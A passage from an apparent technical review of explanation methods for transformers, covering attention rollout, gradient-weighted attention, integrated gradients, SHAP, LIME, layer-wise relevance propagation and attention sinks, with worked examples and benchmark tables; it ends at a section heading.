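Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. As a reference, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a larger pretrained model that classifies film reviews, with input gradients as the reference, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Rollout clearly helped in the small model, but the second test gives little reason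 to expect the same in other models.

### What rollout leaves out

Zhang and von Delft's physics model shows what is missing, because it has no feed-forward networks or normalisation between its two attention layers. If $X$ holds the input vectors and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the layers' value matrices, the output of the two layers is exactly

$$X+A_1XW_1+A_2XW_2+A_2A_1XW_1W_2$$

Rollout replaces this with $\tfrac14(I+A_1+A_2+A_2A_1)X$. It has the right paths, but it gives all four the same factor and drops the value matrices, which determine what each path carries. It also omits the feed-forward networks and normalisation of an ordinary transformer.

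Like attention weights, rollout scores are never negative and don't depend on which class is being explained. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out that evidence for and against a class can therefore add up when it should cancel.

Rollout also loses detail with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of a matrix. It is 0 when all rows are identical. In the example above it is 0.7 for each layer and 0.49 for their product, and twelve such layers would bring it down to about 0.014. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements:

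| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient of the rollout matrix |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.00076 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 |

The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth, but from 11 layers on, rollout gave practically the same row for every token. It therefore lost the pairwise information about which measurements each token had drawn on, which is one of the main reasons to use attention. The shared row differed between trained and untrained models, but this comparison doesn't establish why, or whether the row's ranking of the measurements matters for the predictions. That ranking correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80 between training runs. Its correlation with a gradient-based approximation of SHAP was close to zero over all 72 measurements, although the two methods shared roughly half to three quarters of their top six measurements.

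In text-generating models, a causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so early tokens tend to get more attention, which biases rollout towards them. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* applied rollout to a generative model and reported large artefacts on the last two image patches, which it suggested may also come from the mask.

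### Adding the value vectors

The most direct correction is to include the value vectors in the score. A head adds $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ to token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s vector after multiplication by $W_V$ and $W_O$. Kobayashi and colleagues use the length of this product as the score. In BERT, the separator token often gets a high weight but has a short vector, so its score is low.

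This also gives a principled way of combining heads within a layer, which is to add the vectors first and then measure the length:

$$\Big\|\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}f^h(x_j)\Big\|$$

If two heads add equal and opposite vectors, the vectors sum to zero, as they do in the model. An average of the heads' attention weights cannot show this cancellation.

In the translation model, the correction lowered the alignment error in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. The choice of layer made a much larger difference than the correction, since the average error over all layers was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with vector lengths. The choice of which word to match with the attention also made a much larger difference. When the model reads "a" and produces "student", its attention can be matched with either word. Matching it with the output word raised the best layer's error to 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for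 vector lengths.

A vector's length still has no sign, and it doesn't show whether later layers use the vector.

### Adding gradients

Gradients bring in the rest of the network. The gradient of a class score $s$ with respect to an attention weight measures how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers, heads and query rows. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use a similar product but keep the layers in order, as rollout does:

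$$\bar A=\text{mean over heads of }\max\!\Big(0,\;A\odot\frac{\partial s}{\partial A}\Big),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. After the last layer, they read the classification token's row.

They tested this on a vision transformer by gradually masking an image and recording the average accuracy. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most important parts are masked first and slowly when the least important parts are masked first.

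| Map | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Gradient-weighted | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Rollout does well here, but it almost completely failed in an object detector with a separate encoder and decoder. When Chefer and colleagues turned the maps into outlines of the detected objects, the average precision was 0.1 for their adaptation of rollout, 5.6 for the last layer's attention and 13.1 for the gradient-weighted map.

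Barkan and colleagues also tested how much the attention weights contribute. They kept only the top-scoring 20 or 30% of the words and measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On news articles, it was 0.855 with attention alone, 0.911 with positive gradients alone and 0.921 with the two multiplied together. On long film reviews, the scores were 0.837, 0.946 and 0.949. Most of the improvement over attention alone therefore came from the gradients.

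Setting negative values to zero leaves a map that can show only evidence for a class, and it can make a token that counts against the class appear to support it. Suppose two heads attend to the same token with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the gradients are −2 and 1.5. The products are −1.2 and 0.3, so on balance the token counts against the class. After the negative product becomes zero, the average is 0.15 and the token appears to support the class. Barkan and colleagues defend the step on the grounds that many small negative terms would otherwise outweigh the few positive ones, and their results were worse without it.

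### Attention inside Shapley values

SHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on many groups of tokens, with the rest of the input masked. Eggen and colleagues instead calculate a group's value from the gradient-weighted attention matrix, averaged over layers and heads, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. In the version that worked best overall, a group's value is the sum of its tokens' entries in the classification token's row of this matrix.

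With a plain sum, however, a token adds the same amount to every group. Its Shapley value is then just its own entry, as the paper acknowledges, and the Shapley calculation changes nothing. The method amounts to reading one row of the matrix from which Grad-SAM uses all rows. The results, on the same masking test as before, show how much that matters:

| Method | SST-2 (short reviews) | IMDb (long reviews) | AG News |
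|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention, classification row | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM, all rows | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, classification row | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

When Eggen and colleagues masked the top-scoring words, the gradient-weighted row matched SHAP on SST-2, beat it on IMDb and lost to it on AG News. When they kept only those words, SHAP's choices preserved the prediction better on both IMDb and AG News. So the row is a good substitute for SHAP in these classifiers and takes less compute, but it isn't clearly better.

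### Learning the combination from human rationales

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with a small neural network called ExpNet. For each token, ExpNet takes the attention weights between that token and the classification token, in both directions, from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, for a total of 24 numbers. It learns to predict which words a person would mark as the reason for the label. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. People marked the words in all the test sets, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, marked most of the training data for two of the tasks.

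| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last layer's attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

These F1 scores measure agreement with the human markings. ExpNet came first on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it because it could mark any number of words, while each existing method had to mark a fixed number per task. For grammar that number was 15 tokens, which probably covers most of a typical CoLA sentence and may explain why random marking beat all 12 methods. On a measure that needs no cut-off, ExpNet was best only on sentiment.

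A more basic problem is that training on human rationales rewards plausibility. Half of ExpNet's inputs are last-layer weights from ordinary tokens to the classification token. These weights cannot affect BERT's prediction, because the classifier ignores the vectors they help to produce. Yet on hate speech, a version that used only these weights scored 0.503, higher than the full network, so they evidently help to predict what people will mark. If a classifier relied on something no person would mark, like the labels on the chest X-rays, an explainer trained this way would learn to leave it out. Mihaila accepts that the output reflects annotators' reasoning and is not ground truth.

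### When a corrected map stops being built-in

To make its prediction, the model multiplies value vectors by attention weights and adds up the results, so the weights and the weighted vectors are both built-in quantities. Rollout is most accurately described as a post hoc summary of built-in quantities. It uses only numbers from the forward pass, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats it as a closer readout of the model's own routing than gradient methods. But a standard transformer never computes the rollout matrix, and Abnar and Zuidema call rollout and flow "post hoc methods".

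A gradient-weighted attention map is fully post hoc, because the user has to choose a class and run a backward pass that the model doesn't need for its prediction. ExpNet is even further from a built-in explanation, since it depends on a second trained model and on human judgements. The fact that attention is part of the model therefore doesn't justify using a gradient-weighted map. Such maps can still be useful, since they did better than raw attention in most of these tests.

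### What a paper has to report

"We visualised the attention weights" is not enough for anyone to reproduce a map. A paper should state:

- the exact trained model and input, how the input was split into tokens, and whether special tokens were removed and the remaining scores rescaled;
- which query rows the map uses;
- which layers and heads it uses, how they were combined and in what order, and, for selected heads, the selection rule and the data used to apply it;
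- for rollout, how much weight the identity matrix gets and any correction for masked tokens;
- for gradient-weighted maps, the class and output score, and whether negative values were set to zero before or after averaging the heads;
- for learned combinations, the training data, who or what marked the rationales, and the trained explainer itself;
- whether the map shows one input or an average over many, and how the examples were chosen;
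- any threshold, smoothing or colour scale, and how patch scores were enlarged to the size of the image;
- how much the map changes when the model is trained again from a different random start.

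## Computing post hoc explanations of the same model

A post hoc method explains a single number, so the user first has to choose one. For a classifier, it is usually either a class's score before the final softmax or its probability after it. The choice matters because a word that lowers the score for "dog" without changing the score for "cat" still raises the probability of "cat". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that, for LIME, scores suit a linear explanation because they can take any value, but probabilities are closer to the model's decision. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the chosen number for input $x$.

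### Gradients and gradient times input

Words are discrete, so nobody can take a gradient with respect to a word. The software takes it with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$ instead, which gives a vector $\nabla_{e_t}f$ with as many entries as the embedding. There are several ways to reduce this vector to one score per token. Its length shows how sensitive the output is to the token but has no sign. Gradient times input keeps the sign by taking a dot product:

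$$\text{score}_t=e_t\cdot\nabla_{e_t}f$$

This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming $f$ changes linearly. A zero embedding is therefore the baseline, even though the user never chooses one. Both methods need little compute, since one forward and one backward pass give the scores of all tokens.

The assumption that the output changes linearly with the input often fails. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets a score of 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. In deep networks, gradients can also change erratically between nearby inputs, which makes the scores noisy.

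### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with the flat region by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

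A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and adding points if they do not. The check takes one line of code and catches numerical errors, but it cannot show that the baseline was a good choice.

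For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings, which no real sentence has. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents the least important word possible. For images they suggest a black baseline. This makes the factor $x_i-x'_i$ zero for any black pixel, so the pixel gets no credit even if the model relies on it.

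Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain text-generating models by combining three quantities for each token: a version of rollout that includes the value vectors, the curvature of the output (how fast the gradient itself changes), and the effect of masking the token. Curvature can reveal influence at points where the gradient happens to be zero. But the evidence is hard to judge because, on their own benchmark, HETA scores between 4.25 and 5.10 on a measure that, as they define it, cannot exceed 1 for non-negative attributions like HETA's.

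### Leave-one-out

The most direct method removes one token and runs the model again:

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. A positive score means the token raised the output. Scoring $T$ tokens takes $T+1$ forward passes and no gradients, so the method also works on models that a researcher can only query.

A token's leave-one-out score can depend on how one removes the token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention mask to hide the token from the others. One can also replace it with an "unknown" token, set its embedding to zero, or cut it out of the text, which shifts the positions of all later tokens.

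Leave-one-out scores need not add up to the model's output. You et al. use the function $f=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and setting any one input to zero reduces it to zero, so each input scores 24 and the total is 72. With redundant evidence, the total can instead be too low. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful" and either is enough for a negative verdict, removing one changes nothing, so both words can score zero.

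### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values solve both problems by removing tokens in groups. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In the product example, each input now scores 8, and the scores add up to 24.

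Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. The proof takes $v$ as given, however, and someone has to decide what the model's output is when a feature is absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common answers:

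- Use one fixed reference value for each absent feature.
- Draw the absent features from other examples, ignoring the features that are present (the marginal version).
- Draw them from examples that match the features that are present (the conditional version).

Chen, Janizek and colleagues call the marginal version's scores "true to the model" and the conditional version's scores "true to the data". For example, a model might output $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, in data where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal version gives all 0.5 to $x_1$, and the conditional version gives 0.25 to each. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent and so in effect computes the marginal one. Researchers who report "SHAP values"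 should say which version they used.

An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ groups, which is over a million for 20 tokens. Kernel SHAP instead samples groups and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving each group the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to groups with very few or nearly all of the features, which reveal the most about single features. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) ran it on a vision transformer, dividing each image into about 100 regions and using 2,000 samples per image. They did not run it on large language models because of the computation required.

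Even two methods whose scores add up to the same total can divide that total differently among the inputs. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the full score of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

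### LIME

LIME also fits a linear model to outputs for partly deleted inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words or image regions the copy still contains. $D$ measures how far the copy is from the original. The term $\Omega$ limits the number of words in the explanation. For text, the procedure is:

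1. Pick at random how many distinct words to remove, and then which ones.
2. Replace every occurrence of those words with an "unknown" token and run the model.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Fit the linear model, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original, and report its coefficients as the words' scores.

LIME's user chooses the units to remove, what replaces them, the kernel width $\sigma$ and the number of words to report. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets its weights by rules of thumb, so its coefficients generally aren't Shapley values and need not add up to the output. The choice of units also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a label that no list of image regions can explain because the colour is everywhere.

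LIME requires one forward pass per altered copy. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes per image for a large image network. Because the copies are random, the scores vary between runs, so it is worth running LIME several times and reporting the spread.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

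Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. It starts with the output score as the total "relevance" and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j=\sum_i x_iW_{ij}$, the basic rule is

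$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a neuron, which makes its value 3, and the neuron has a relevance of 6. The inputs then get 8 and −2, which again add up to 6. LRP has no explicit baseline, but Lundberg and Lee note that it amounts to using zero as the reference for every neuron. What the user has to choose is a rule for each kind of layer.

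Relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers, which contain operations that older networks lacked. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers were unreliable. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors. It also treats the divisor in a normalisation layer as a constant, because the layer would otherwise absorb nearly all the relevance. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions left out the feed-forward networks.

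AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance through the attention weights. An attention layer adds up products of a weight and a value, and AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value. The half that reaches the weights then passes through the softmax to the scores:

$$R_{s_i}=s_i\Big(R_{a_i}-a_i\sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is a score and $a_i$ the resulting attention weight. The softmax absorbs some of the relevance, because it produces non-zero weights even when all scores are zero. Earlier rules that passed all the relevance through the softmax could produce values as large as $10^{15}$ in a case where AttnLRP's were between −4 and 4. The relevance that reaches the scores is split equally between the queries and keys.

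AttnLRP takes little more computation than a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it as gradient times input, with a few changes to how the backward pass treats attention, normalisation and non-linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues provide a library, LXT, for running it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP directly to the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients, so LRP doesn't need new code for each architecture. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers leave out the relevance of token positions.

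Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on a masking test like the one Chefer and colleagues used. The score is the gap between the curve for masking the least important inputs first and the curve for masking the most important first, so higher is better and random rankings score about zero.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word |
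|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in all three columns, but the comparison put integrated gradients at a disadvantage by using only 20 points for it. On images, most of the gain came from a different rule for linear layers, which strengthens contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. CP-LRP scored 6.06 with this rule and 2.53 without it. The rule has a parameter that the user has to tune for each model and data set.

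LRP's scores also depend on how a programmer wrote the model, a flaw that gradients and leave-one-out do not share. You et al. show this with the product $2\times3\times4=24$. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, equal splitting gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. In two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's scores correlated at only 0.79. The softmax in a standard transformer rules out this reordering, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

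You et al. also measured how well several methods correlate with leave-one-out on BERT. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for rollout and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On long reviews, both versions of LRP scored about 0.25. These low correlations don't prove that LRP is wrong, because when You et al. removed many words from the long reviews in order of importance, both versions beat leave-one-out by a factor of about two. Long reviews probably repeat themselves, and removing one word at a time is a poor way to find words that provide the same evidence.

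### How gradients and LIME relate to attention in a one-layer model

For a simple enough model, these explanations have formulas that contain the attention weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives them for a text classifier with one multi-head attention layer followed directly by a linear output layer. The only query that affects the output is the classification token's, $q$. For one head, the output is $f=\sum_t\alpha_tu_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$ and $u_t=w\cdot v_t$ is the token's value $v_t$ after the output layer, whose parameters are $w$. With several heads, the model averages their outputs.

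Their first theorem gives the exact gradient for one head:

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\,W_V^\top w+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt d}\,(u_t-f)\,W_K^\top q$$

The two terms describe the two ways a change in a token's embedding affects the output. The first term is the effect of changing the content the token passes on while the attention weights stay fixed. It involves the value matrix and the output layer, which an attention map leaves out. The second term is the effect of changing the token's key, which changes how much attention the token gets. This term contains $u_t-f$ because more attention to a token raises the output only if the token's value, $u_t$, is above the current output, $f$.

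Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, so gradients and attention are bound to be related in this model. With one head, the vector $W_V^\top w$ is also the same for every token. If the second term is small, ranking tokens by the length of their gradients therefore gives exactly the attention ranking. Agreement between the two is then a consequence of the formula, and it would be a mistake to count the gradient as independent evidence for the attention map. The sign is a different matter. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives

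$$e_t\cdot\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_tu_t+\alpha_t(u_t-f)\,s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the token's scaled score before the softmax. This can be negative, which an attention weight cannot. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, gradient times input and LIME both showed that the word "questionable" counted against a positive verdict. Attention gave the highest weight to "popular", unlike all the other methods.

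The second theorem approximates the score that LIME gives to a word when the number of altered copies is very large. For one head and a word that occurs once, at position $j$, it is

$$\beta_j\approx\tfrac32\,\big(\alpha_ju_j-\alpha_ru_r\big)$$

The first product is the word's attention weight times its value after the output layer. The second is the same product for the "unknown" token $r$ that LIME puts in the word's place. A word with a high weight can therefore score zero, either because the output layer maps its value to zero or because the replacement contributes just as much. LIME's scores therefore also depend on the embedding of the unknown token, which has nothing to do with the word.

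The formula is less exact than it looks. The proof assumes that all words are different, that the text is short compared with the model's maximum length, and that no score is much larger than the others. Every attention weight is then small, so the theorem doesn't cover a head that concentrates on one or two tokens, which is the case that makes the most striking attention maps. It also seems to leave something out. Replacing a word changes the softmax total and so slightly changes the weight of every other token. Each change is negligible, but there are hundreds of them. When all weights are small, direct calculation gives the effect of one replacement as approximately

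$$\alpha_j(u_j-f)-\alpha_r(u_r-f)$$

This matches the theorem's bracket only if the output $f$ is close to zero or the replacement gets about the same weight as the word it replaces. The constant 3/2 also looks too large, because a linear regression on a nearly linear function should return that function's coefficients. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, since it is the same for every word.

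Both theorems apply to a single-layer model without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Neither formula holds as written in a deeper model, where the value vectors above the first layer mix several tokens. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads and compared LIME with the average attention in its first layer. For one negative review, the correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 after they took absolute values. This suggests some relation remains in deeper models, but the result comes from a single document.

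### What it means to remove a token

A small invented example shows how far these methods can differ even within one attention step. Three tokens have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values after the output layer are 0, +2 and −1. The output is

$$0.6\times0+0.3\times2+0.1\times(-1)=0.5$$

Attention ranks token 1 first, although its direct contribution to the sum is 0. If we delete token 1 and let softmax redistribute its weight, the other two weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises to 1.25. The output rises because token 1 held 60% of the attention, which reduced the weights on the other two tokens. Deleting token 2 instead lowers the output to −0.143, and deleting token 3 raises it to 0.667.

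The table gives the scores for several procedures. For procedures that remove a token, the score is the original output minus the new one, so a positive number means the token raised the output. The gradient and AttnLRP rows use the scaled scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which produce these weights.

| Procedure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 |
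| Set the value to 0, keep the weights | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Set the value to the average, 0.5, keep the weights | −0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Delete the token and renormalise | −0.75 | 0.643 | −0.167 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Shapley values, with deletion | −0.33 | 1.37 | −0.54 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Gradient times input | −0.54 | 1.09 | −0.10 | 2, 1, 3 |
| AttnLRP | −0.13 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 2, 1, 3 |

The three ways of removing a single token give three different rankings, and none of them contains an error. Setting the value to zero measures what the token's content adds, which is also what CP-LRP reports for this model. Deleting the token measures what would happen if it had never been there, including the attention it would have left to the others. The effect of deletion is

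$$\frac{\alpha_t\,(u_t-f)}{1-\alpha_t}$$

so what matters is how far the token's value is from the current output, not how far it is from zero. Shapley values use deletion too, but they also count what each token does when the others are absent. With no tokens at all the model has no output, and the table assumes 0 for that case.

Deletion ranks the tokens in the same order as attention here, but only by coincidence. If token 1 had a value of 0.5 instead of 0, the output would be 0.8. Deleting token 1 would then raise the output by 0.45 and deleting token 2 would lower it by 0.51, so deletion would rank token 2 first even though the attention weights would be the same.

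## Recognising when high attention does not mean high influence

In the three-token example, the token with 60% of the attention had a value of 0. Trained language models contain more extreme cases. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large language model, goes to the beginning-of-text marker, which is the same in every prompt.

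### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention whatever the text is about. The name comes from work on running language models over endless text while storing only the most recent tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of storage, and keeping four of them restored the predictions.

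*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this definition on ordinary text and 91% on random strings of tokens, so the weight can hardly reflect meaning. The first token's value vector was also much shorter than those of other tokens. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 would add a vector of length 0.09 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 would add one of length 0.5.

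The sink still has an effect because it reduces the other tokens' weights. If the sink in this example were removed and softmax gave the other token all the attention, that token's contribution would rise from 0.5 to 5. Barbero and colleagues show a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and the apostrophe has the longest value vector. Otherwise the head attends to the beginning marker, whose value vector is the shortest, so it changes the residual stream very little.

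### Why models form sinks

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that this forces a sink to form in one task, where the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. As a single-layer model's error approaches zero, its attention at every unmarked position must concentrate almost entirely on one fixed token. Models with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, solved the task without a sink. The task is artificial, but Gu and colleagues also found that sinks did not form in language models of up to a billion parameters when they replaced softmax with a function that does not normalise the weights.

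The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward layer gives the first token's vector a few enormous entries. Normalisation then makes all the other entries tiny by comparison, so the token's key is nearly the same for every text, and many heads learn queries that match it. Sinks do not depend on entries this large, however. Adding a normalisation step cut the largest entry from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink stayed at about 45%.

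Researchers agree less about what sinks are good for. Barbero and colleagues argue that they prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the beginning marker was missing. As their theory predicts, the models they trained on longer texts had stronger sinks.

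Sun and colleagues got a different result when they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of heads with a sink only from 42% to 46%. But when they trained the model only on its predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the share fell to 13% and the predictions were no worse. They conclude that sinks mainly let a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. Both accounts treat the sink as a way to switch a head off, but this experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that long texts make sinks necessary.

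### Designs that remove sinks

If a sink is a makeshift off switch, a model with a proper one shouldn't need it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate with values between 0 and 1:

$$o_i=\sigma(x_iW_g)\odot\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the token doing the attending, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. They compared several kinds of gate in a 15-billion-parameter model:

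| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 7.3% |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% |
| Gate on the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can close, differs between heads, and depends on the attending token, as one would expect of an off switch. Prediction also improved slightly. Sun and colleagues found much the same in their own models, where a gate of this kind cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%.

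A gated model's attention maps look cleaner but don't necessarily show influence more accurately. The average gate value in the best version was only 0.116. A head can have a sharp map while its gate blocks nearly all of its output, and the map no longer contains a sink that would help the reader notice this. Anyone who publishes such a map should also show the gate values.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes a related design from the language model gpt-oss. Each head learns a constant $b$ that takes a share of the softmax without belonging to any token:

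$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights on real tokens can now add up to much less than 1, so the attention map alone shows when a head is adding little to the output.

### Artefacts and registers in vision transformers

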